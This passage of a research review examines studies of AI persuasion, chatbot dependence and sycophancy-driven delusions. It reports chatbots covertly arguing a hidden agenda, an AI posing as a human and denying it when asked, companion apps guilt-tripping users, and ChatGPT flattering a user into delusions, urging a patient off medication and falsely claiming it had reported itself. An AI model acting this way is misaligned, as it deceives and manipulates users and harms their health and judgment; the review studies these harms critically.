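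The average of 0.034 SD includes all those people, so it understates the effect on the people the chatbot tried to persuade. To correct for this, Velez and colleagues divided the average by the share of people who received an argument, which was about 51% among those who answered the final survey. The share was below 60% partly because the chatbot sometimes mentioned UBI without clearly arguing its side. If the other 49% didn't move, the people who received an argument moved about twice the average. The resulting estimate is 0.068 SD (confidence interval 0 to 0.136), which is less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

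People used the chatbot for eight weeks, but we can infer little from that about how many persuasive conversations they had or how long these were. Across the whole covert group, including people who skipped the final survey, 44% had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its side. Those who did averaged 2.7 such conversations. The sentences naming UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation, so these people read roughly 150 words about it in eight weeks. The open conversation contained 212 words in one sitting.

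The difference in words is too small to explain the difference in effect. People may find it easier to ignore a remark in a conversation about something else than an argument that answers their own objections. The 2.7 conversations were also spread over eight weeks, or about one every three weeks, which left plenty of time for the effect of each to fade.

### No sign of growth, but a weak test for it

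If the effect of the chatbot's arguments had built up over time, the gap between the covert group and the others should have widened. Seven weekly surveys showed no such trend. The differences ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none was distinguishable from zero. But each survey included only one question about UBI, and for most of the period, most of the covert group had received none of the chatbot's arguments.

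Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who received more persuasion changed their views more. They used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to simulate how often the covert chatbot would have raised UBI. They did this rather than count actual persuasive conversations because the topics people chose during the experiment might reflect changes in their views. The third of participants with whom the chatbot was predicted to raise UBI most often went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but they were no more persuaded.

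The experiment was too small to show whether more persuasive conversations have a larger effect, though. If the effect were exactly proportional to the number of conversations, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and the margin of error for each third alone is about ±0.06 SD. People who often talk about money may also have firmer opinions about UBI, which could hide an effect of the extra conversations. Ruling this out would require randomly assigning people to different numbers of persuasive conversations.

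### Users noticed, and liked the service less

The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased (by 0.12 SD) or trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to keep using the service or recommend it to a friend, by 0.11 SD each, or about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

This is the opposite of dependence, although the evidence is self-reported. The covert group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the service as much. But the researchers paid everyone to have ten conversations a week, so the message count is a poor guide to who would have quit the service without pay.

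People found the open conversation far more obviously persuasive (1.55 SD above a neutral chat), yet it still moved them ten times as far. So recognising a persuasion attempt is not much protection on its own. The drawback for a company is that users can avoid a chatbot that argues with them. Velez and colleagues conclude that to have a larger effect, a company would have to raise its subject more often or argue harder, and either would make the attempt easier to detect.

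Their experiment also shows that people seldom ask about some subjects. Questions about abortion made up 0.04% of conversations on the service and questions about immigration 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. Simon (2026) argues more generally, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that it may be hard to turn an AI's persuasive ability into real-world influence.

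### After the persuasion stopped

Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks after the first to see whether the effects lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows whether that effect lasted once the chatbot stopped mentioning UBI. They also lost the follow-up to the open conversation, whose effect was large enough to track.

The social media test, which the researchers ran during the familiarization period, fills part of the gap. The positive chatbot's effect, compared with the balanced one, fell from 0.168 SD to 0.101 SD after three weeks. It was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD in four surveys over the following weeks. After nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero.

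One belief seemed to last longer than the rest. Eight weeks after the chatbot stopped promoting social media, the people it tried to persuade were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider it harmful. Perhaps a claim about what experts think is easier to retain than a general opinion. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers asked five questions in each of seven surveys and had not preregistered the experiment.

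The chatbot in the social media test also had a hidden instruction, but it still shifted opinions because participants had a reason to discuss the subject. The main difficulty in the UBI experiment was getting people into a conversation where persuasion could happen.

### Four weekly debates in Italy

The Talk2AI experiment removed that difficulty by making people discuss the same subject every week. The 770 Italians whose data Carrillo and colleagues kept had four conversations with the same AI model about climate change, anxiety about maths, or health misinformation. Each person wrote ten messages per session, starting with at least 50 words on their own position. The model had to point out fallacies and keep the user on the subject. The researchers also gave users ready-made challenges to put to the model, such as asking whether it was sure.

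In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), participants rated after each session how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. The two ratings seem to conflict. People who began highly convinced rarely became much less so, and a typical conviction rating moved by only about ten points out of 100 from one week to the next. Yet many participants rated the change in their opinion at between 60 and 90 out of 100.

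Carrillo and colleagues suggest that people can feel influenced by a conversation without giving up their position. That is plausible, but the timing and wording of the questions allow other explanations. Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so any immediate drop had already happened. And someone who had changed their mind by week four could write a new opening argument and truthfully report being convinced of it, so their rating could stay stable even though their view had changed.

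The experiment also had no control group, so we can't tell how people's answers would have changed over four weeks without the AI. The model's task was to criticise arguments, not to promote a particular conclusion, so the experiment is better evidence about how people react to a persistent critic than about whether a campaign of persuasion would work.

The title's claim about "psychologically susceptible" people rests mainly on who reported changing their opinion. People who trusted AI more reported more change, as did those who were more agreeable, extraverted or fond of effortful thinking. Measured characteristics of the people and conversations explained about 17% of the variation in reported change, and adding a term for each person's general tendency to report change raised this to 55%. Individual differences clearly mattered, but some may be differences in how people answer questions.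 Someone who trusts AI might more readily credit it with changing their mind, and some people give high ratings to everything.

The researchers acknowledge that they relied on self-reports and a hypothetical donation, and had no delayed follow-up. For the donation, participants imagined having €100 and chose how much of it to give to a relevant charity. Personal and conversational characteristics predicted the donation less well than any other outcome.

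### How scam workers use AI

Romance-baiting operations depend on far more frequent and personal contact than these two experiments involved. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in or around such operations in Southeast Asia. Of these workers, 115 were low-level, and most of those were survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

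In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff found victims and built relationships with them. This work consists almost entirely of text messages, which makes it a natural candidate for automation. The remaining staff included senior people who took over when it was time to get the money. The 87% figure may not hold elsewhere.

From late 2024, the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 they interviewed said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an operation in which AI ran the whole relationship. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper, and that the final stage was too important to leave to a machine. These interviews ended in 2025, so the cost comparison may already be out of date. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the sample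 may not represent the whole industry, but since all 34 used AI, its use is probably at least common.

One victim's account shows how slowly trust can turn into compliance. The victim thought the investment was risky and refused it for a long time. The fraudster accepted the refusals, apologised for any discomfort and talked about a future together, and the victim gradually gave in. A test that ended after the first refusal would have recorded the persuasion as a failure.

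### A week with a person and a disguised AI

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could build that kind of trust. They recruited volunteers from a university community and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer messaged two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to pass as a person.

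The conversations were friendly rather than romantic, and the researchers monitored them for signs of distress. Both partners followed a similar plan to build rapport through attention and emotional support. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Before the researchers revealed the deception, the volunteers filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted and felt connected to each partner.

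| Outcome for the 22 people who finished | AI compared with human partner |
|---|---|
| Overall trust | Higher for the AI (p = 0.007) |
| Emotional trust | Higher for the AI (p = 0.004) |
| Sense of connection | Higher for the AI (p = 0.020) |
| Seeing the partner as reliable | No clear difference (p = 0.076) |
| Trust in the online conversation | No clear difference (p = 0.085) |
| Installed the app | 46% for the AI, 18% for the human |

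The p-value of 0.007 is good evidence that volunteers trusted the AI more than the human, but it doesn't measure how much more. Each volunteer's score for the AI minus their score for the human was, on average, about 0.64 times the standard deviation of those differences. (The paper labels this figure *r*, which usually means a correlation, but it fits the p-value only as a standardised difference.) With 22 people, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 1.1. The UBI experiment used a different unit, so its 0.36 is not comparable with this 0.64.

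The result for the app is less certain. Of the 22 people, ten (46%) agreed to the AI's request and four (18%) agreed to the human's, a difference of six. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people installed both apps, which can't be worked out from the percentages. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If nobody agreed to both, it is about 0.18, and the gap could easily be chance.

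The two requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app. Swapping the apps between partners for half the volunteers would have removed this problem.

### Who stayed, and whom they were comparing

Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to lack of time or interest rather than harm, but people who enjoy messaging strangers were probably more likely to stay. The researchers argue that university volunteers are more digitally literate than many fraud victims, so the danger to other people may be greater. That might be true, but volunteers in a university study also have good reason to assume a request from their partner is safe.

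The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did the messaging as part of their job. Real scammers have months of practice, and many face violence if they fail to meet their targets. So the study shows that an AI outperformed a few briefly trained employees, but not that it would outperform a professional fraudster.

Volunteers also typically sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and it restarted conversations after long silences. They may have trusted it more because they talked to it more, or the reverse. One volunteer called its company "almost addictive", which could be a sign of dependence, but a comment made after a week of required contact can't establish that.

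During the week, some volunteers suspected they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them decided their partner was human. One asked directly and believed the denial. Yet when the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since small oddities are easier to interpret once people know an AI was involved. But guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers must have noticed something. They kept trusting their partner despite these clues, much as some fraud victims explain away inconsistencies in a fraudster's story.

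The study can't show that trust grew during the week, because volunteers rated their partners only at the end. It also had no group that received the request on the first day. If four in ten people would install a harmless app for a pleasant stranger after ten minutes, the week of conversation added little. A longer study might resolve this, but the researchers kept this one to seven days to limit the risk of emotional attachment.

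### Why the results are compatible

Eight weeks of contact with one AI persuaded hardly anyone, while seven days with another produced trust and compliance. The experiments differed in almost every important way, which may explain the different results.

| | Velez and colleagues | Carrillo and colleagues | Gressel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the main analysis | 2,566 | 770 | 22 |
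| Contact | Everyday use for eight weeks | Four weekly debates | At least 15 minutes a day for a week |
| What people thought they were talking to | An AI | An AI | A person |
| What the AI was for | General help, with occasional arguments about UBI | Criticising the person's reasoning | Building trust, then asking a favour |
| Main outcomes | Opinion of UBI | Conviction and self-reported change | Trust and installing an app |
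| Comparison | The same chatbot without the instruction | None | A human partner |

The shorter study exposed participants to far more AI influence. Over seven days, each volunteer spent at least 105 minutes with the disguised AI, and all of that time served to build the relationship. In the UBI experiment, the chatbot had weeks to earn trust by being useful, but its hidden arguments took up only a few sentences of conversations about other things.

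The outcomes also differed in whether people had to change their minds. Someone who opposes UBI has to give up a view to be persuaded, but someone can install a puzzle app for a friend without changing their mind about anything. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that AI's effects on attitudes and behavior were uncorrelated. Attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the increase in petition signing came mainly from people who already supported it. An AI could therefore be good at getting people to act even if it is poor at changing their beliefs.

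Deception about identity may matter too. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that process. The UBI chatbot hid its aim but gave reasons. The disguised AI's advantage came from a friendship with someone who didn't exist, so volunteers had no argument to examine. Gressel and colleagues didn't include an AI that admitted what it was, so it's unclear how much of the trust depended on the disguise.

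Trusting an AI more doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking with an AI adviser, a human adviser or no adviser. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations, which involved real incentives, did not differ between the groups. The advisers discussed the decision without first spending a week building a friendship in order to ask for something. People are also less willing to give up money than the few seconds it takes to install an app, and Gressel and colleagues caution against reading their 46% as a prediction of how many people would lose money.

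## Dependence on chatbots: trials lasting weeks

People who come to depend on a chatbot for advice or company may be easier to influence later, even if none of their beliefs have changed yet, because they consult it first and hear fewer objections from anyone else. The main trials of dependence, which lasted from five days to four weeks, looked for signs of dependence but did not test whether it made people easier to influence.

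### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial, run at MIT with OpenAI, in which people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of subject. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row, so the results leave out many of the people who lost interest most easily.

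Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence (distress when away from the chatbot and a sense of needing it) and problematic use (compulsive use that harms other parts of life). Emotional dependence was low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers had not measured it earlier, so the baseline includes any attachment that formed in the first few days.

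At the end, people using the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower on dependence than text users who had spent the same amount of time, and people using the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower. This comparison is less reliable than one based on random assignment alone, because the voices affected how long people talked, with an average of 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.4 for text. A text user who spent six minutes a day was therefore keener than most of the text group, while an expressive-voice user who spent six minutes was typical. If keener people become more dependent, adjusting for time would make text look worse even if voice made no difference.

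In the trial's best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with less contact with other people, even after adjustment for their earlier scores. Dependence was 0.10 points higher for each standard deviation of extra daily use. But Fang and colleagues set only a minimum amount of use, and participants chose how much more to use the chatbot. Someone who already feels a need for it will probably use it longer, and someone whose friend moves away halfway through the month might too.

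The trial also had few very heavy users. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers required, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Loneliness fell slightly across the sample, but every group used a chatbot, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT or the time of year caused the drop.

In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional content in more than three million ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of it. The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users, some of whom had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day. These heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though most people in both groups did not. Dependence may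 be just as concentrated, in which case a trial's average would hide it.

### Liking and wanting

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions with different personalities. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed emotional topics or UK politics, and whether the AI had memory of earlier conversations.

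Research on addiction distinguishes liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern using ratings from 0 to 100.

In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to four points, partly because people grew to like the relationship-avoiding versions more. Yet over the month, people with a relationship-seeking AI were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The effects were largest with a moderately warm AI, and the warmest version put some people off.

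Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, these differences are good evidence that warmth increases attachment. The evidence that attachment grows over time is weaker. Sadness at parting rose by about two points a week across all versions, but most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They could have been reacting to that loss more than showing an attachment that had deepened over four weeks.

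Emotional topics raised a measure of reliance by 8.6 points compared with politics, about three times the effect of a warm personality. But the measure covered whether people had acted on the AI's advice or wanted to discuss problems with it, and a debate about UK policy contains little advice to act on. Some of the difference may therefore come from the subject rather than deeper dependence.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 23% of them, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of "dependency formation". That is less than the 28% expected by chance if the two changes were unrelated, since wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41% (0.68 × 0.41). The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more useful. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a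 relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one more for every 11 when a relationship-seeking AI was combined with emotional topics.

One belief did change without anyone arguing for it. People who had spent the month with a relationship-seeking AI were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious. Researchers found no such effect a month later in a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation. So a long relationship with an AI can alter what someone believes about it, which could affect how much weight they give its advice.

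### Memory, flattery and advice

Companies increasingly let chatbots remember their users, which might make the chatbots harder to give up. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with 992 people, who talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third's had no information about them.

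People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the AI. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a session in all three groups. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that memory had little effect on attachment over four weeks, though it made people see the AI as slightly more of a friend.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute the growing closeness to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but they randomised only the personalisation, and everyone in the analysis had the same five sessions. The topics also seem to have come in a fixed order, starting with the ideals of a healthy relationship and moving on to a person's boundaries with someone in their life. The more personal subjects could have made the later conversations feel more intimate. A group that had only one or two conversations on the same topics would have helped separate these explanations.

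After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take the AI's advice than the third group. This may be because the personalised AIs had different instructions from the start, a difference the researchers note. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when an AI seems to know them too soon, but that can't explain the result in the memory group, whose AI had nothing to remember yet. After that session, willingness to take advice rose in every group.

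In a final task, the AI suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People with a personalised AI accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. The memory group did accept more of the plausible ones. However, accepting a good suggestion is little evidence of dependence, and the researchers had not planned this comparison.

Flattery may matter more than memory. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups. Three groups discussed personal problems with an AI in 12 conversations over three weeks. The AI affirmed the views of one group, challenged those of another and was neutral with the third. The fourth group had no AI conversations. People in all three AI groups still preferred to ask close friends and family for advice,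 but the preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the affirming AI than with the neutral one.

People with the affirming AI were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with others. The difference is small, but a change like this could make someone easier to influence later. A person who still sees friends but no longer talks to them about difficult decisions has lost a check on bad advice. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test whether the change made anyone more likely to accept a false claim.

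### Relief from loneliness, and how long it lasts

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) report a week-long experiment in which people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot than just before. Participants had underestimated how much it would help. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week, but it did so in the control group too. The researchers suggest that the daily questions about how people were feeling may themselves have seemed caring.

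Longer trials have found little lasting benefit. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. New students may be unusually open to making friends, so texting a stranger might help an isolated 80-year-old less.

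In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or in their relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

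Kirk and colleagues found that a relationship-seeking AI lifted people's mood after a conversation, but less so as the weeks passed. By the end of the month, it had made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health compared with a colder AI. The estimates are precise enough to rule out all but small differences between the two. Both groups used a chatbot, so the results don't show that using one has no effect.

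### Does loneliness lead to use, or use to loneliness?

If lonely people turn to chatbots, heavy users will be lonelier than others even if chatbots are harmless. Following the same people over time can show which change tends to come first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times in a year.

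The results depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but there was no significant evidence of the reverse effect. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says loneliness draws people to AI companionship, which may then make them lonelier.

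Chatbot use can come before a rise in loneliness without causing it. Suppose someone's relationship ends in March. They start talking to a chatbot in April, and by June, when the sympathetic phone calls have stopped, they feel lonelier than ever. The break-up could have caused both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, then 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. The researchers argue that chatbots displace human company. But they compared chatbot use and in-person contact within the same survey, so people might equally have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of others. Nearly two-thirds of the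 original sample also did not take the second survey.

A trial that takes AI away avoids much of this problem. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Compared with the one-day group, people in the two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely and met more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still 0.16 SD less lonely.

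This is the best evidence that using AI can itself make people lonelier, and it doesn't depend on companion chatbots, since about 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some said that during the ban they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. The benefit was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it, which fits poorly with the idea that the heaviest users suffer most.

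The effects are small, however, and participants knew which group they were in. People who have just gone two weeks without AI may expect to feel more sociable, and answer accordingly. More of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%) missed the survey at the end of the ban, but reweighting the results to allow for this gave similar estimates. The trial can't show whether loneliness also leads people to use AI, so AI use and loneliness could each increase the other.

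### What the measures miss

None of the measures in these studies captures dependence on its own.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | How isolated someone feels | Whether the chatbot has anything to do with it |
| Emotional dependence | Distress without the chatbot and a sense of needing it | Reliance that feels like mere convenience |
| Problematic use | Compulsive use that harms other parts of life | Harm the user hasn't noticed |
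| Contact with others | How often or how long someone sees people | Whether they confide in any of them |
| Separation distress | Sadness when a conversation ends | Whether they would go out of their way to return |
| Saying goodbye | Willingness to spend time on a farewell | Whether they are attached or just polite |
| Stopping when asked | Whether someone can stay away for a set period | People who would refuse to try |

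Kirk and colleagues checked what people reported about themselves by looking at whether they chose to say goodbye to their AI at the end of the month. Although it took extra time, 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had talked to an AI only once, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in that group. So more than half of the goodbyes might have happened even if people had talked to the AI only once. People with the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often, and 16% of them felt worse afterwards, so the farewell meant different things to different people.

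Self-reports can also differ from usage records. Two weeks after the ban in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people in the two-week group reported using AI much less than the others did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, recorded use did not differ significantly between the groups. The records may have been too variable to reveal a real reduction, or people may have overestimated how much they had changed their habits.

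Contact with others is especially easy to misread. A questionnaire that counts visits would give the same support score to someone who confides only in a chatbot, or hides a fraud from their family, as to someone who discusses everything.

### Reliance without a fraudster

Joyce's online suitors wanted her money, so they set out to become the people she confided in. A chatbot can become a confidant without anyone planning it. Developers often train models on which responses people prefer in short conversations, which is where a relationship-seeking AI had its greatest advantage in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, 55% wanted to continue with the one that affirmed their views, mainly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. A company that gave people what they chose would end up encouraging reliance.

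Some companies may deliberately encourage dependence. The review of AI companions describes an audit of six popular companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as attempts to make them feel guilty for leaving. These messages kept people talking longer.

Other chatbots encourage users to spend time with people, whereas a romance fraudster who wants secrecy has every reason not to. Fang and colleagues used software to classify ChatGPT's messages and found that, in the text version, about 23% reminded users of the value of human connection and 15% suggested social activities. A helpful chatbot can still reduce users' contact with other people if it answers questions they would otherwise have called someone to ask.

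People also seem to find it easier to leave a chatbot than a fraudster. Of the 439 Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached after a year, 108 had stopped using it. By contrast, some romance-fraud victims got back in touch with the fraudster despite their relatives' efforts to stop them. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, at least 214 of the 306 people assigned to go two weeks without AI did so, for an $80 bonus. But the researchers admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone too attached to accept that offer.

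## False beliefs that grew in long chatbot conversations

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025, or about 14 hours a day. By comparison, the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' month-long ChatGPT trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Brooks came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the codes protecting banks and governments. He had no history of mental illness, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

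Journalists often call cases like this "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a broad loss of contact with reality that can include hallucinations and disorganised speech, but many of the reported cases involve only delusions. American psychiatrists define delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence, so a delusion is an extreme case of entrenchment.

### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

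Milton (2026) quotes the conversation at length in *Man vs. Machine*. On May 6, after watching a video about pi with his son, Brooks told ChatGPT that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Within 36 messages, it told him he had "pierced the veil". When Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy." He had used ChatGPT for years, for recipes and work emails and to talk through the end of his marriage, and had come to trust it.

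ChatGPT soon claimed that the theory had broken modern encryption and urged Brooks to warn the authorities. On May 15 he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others. Two days later, ChatGPT told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him. His grandiose belief had now led to a persecutory one, and he began peering through his curtains before going out and looking for agents when he took his son to school.

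Brooks kept looking for a second opinion. Four friends who saw screenshots were enthusiastic. Google's chatbot Gemini replied that if the theory worked, he would be a modern Einstein. His older brother was the first to object strongly, telling him to snap out of it. Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother suspected mania and that he was "downplaying it to him now." The chatbot replied sympathetically, argued that his ideas weren't delusions of grandeur, and offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother, adding that he didn't need his brother to believe him.

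By May 24, almost none of the experts Brooks had contacted had replied. He went back to Gemini and this time described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. For about half an hour he pasted answers back and forth between Gemini and ChatGPT, until he was sure the theory was false. ChatGPT then apologised and claimed to have reported itself to OpenAI's staff, which it had no way of doing.

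Gemini had encouraged Brooks's belief when he asked a leading question, and ended it when he later asked a neutral one. But he had serious doubts by then, and he did the checking himself. Nobody knows whether Gemini's answer would have convinced him a week earlier, or if his brother had shown it to him.

Other beliefs lasted longer. Joe Alary, also from Ontario, spent five months and more than $25,000 on an AI companion that he thought was leading him to a unified theory of physics. A stay in a psychiatric ward didn't change his mind. He stopped believing when programmers he had hired found that he had been overwriting the same file every day and that what remained was meaningless.

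### Two patients whose chatbots contradicted their doctors

Clinical reports tell us more about what else was happening in a person's life. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a mission. He was already being treated for psychosis when his parents noticed that he was becoming more secretive. A support worker learned that he spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah, "the only person that understands me". Noah had agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip his medication.

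The clinicians talked with the patient about the harm Noah's advice had done, explained how chatbots work, and agreed with him on limits to his use of Noah. They avoided debating whether Noah was right. The patient also switched to long-acting injections and joined an in-person support group. Over about three months, he became less convinced of his delusions and began to complain that the chatbot had misled him. Because these measures overlapped, it is impossible to say which helped most, and the injections may account for most of the improvement.

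*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) includes extracts from another patient's transcript. The man, who was in his 30s, had taken large amounts of psilocybin and ketamine, along with cocaine and alcohol, then slept about five hours over six nights. He believed that his brain had been perfected and had a special connection to AI. ChatGPT told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked why he was in hospital, it replied that from the outside, his awakening could "look like mania or psychosis". He refused an antipsychotic, partly on its advice, and later wrote that he had ignored his family, friends and doctors.

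As part of his care plan, the hospital banned him from using ChatGPT. He improved over two weeks, had a milder setback, and eventually recovered without medication. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were a more likely cause of the episode than the chatbot. But the transcript shows ChatGPT arguing against a correction that doctors were trying to make at the time.

### How agreement can become a spiral

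Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user or flatter them. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings, and people often rate agreeable answers highly. In a long conversation, it can create a loop. The user suggests an idea, the model agrees and elaborates, and the user returns with a stronger version, which the model also supports. In nine days, this loop turned a remark about dimensions into a supposed threat to global security. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran the company's safety tools on one of Brooks's conversations, which had more than 200 messages. The tools classified 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement, and 91% as flattering him for being unique.

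Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether the loop could mislead a perfectly rational user (*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, 2026). The user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, she voices one of them, and the more confident she is in a claim, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one, and tells her one. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports what she just said, and may invent it.

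If she assumes the chatbot is impartial, each misleading fact multiplies her odds for the false claim by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and each accurate fact divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, she passes 99% confidence in the false claim once she has received 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones, because 1.5¹² is about 130.

Banning invented facts doesn't remove the problem. When the user states the false claim, at least one of the two true facts will support it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and the sycophantic chatbot will choose one that does. When she states the true claim, she gets a misleading fact only if both facts are misleading, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). With these numbers, once she is more than about 71% confident in the false claim, more than half of the chatbot's replies will strengthen her mistake, even though every reply is true.

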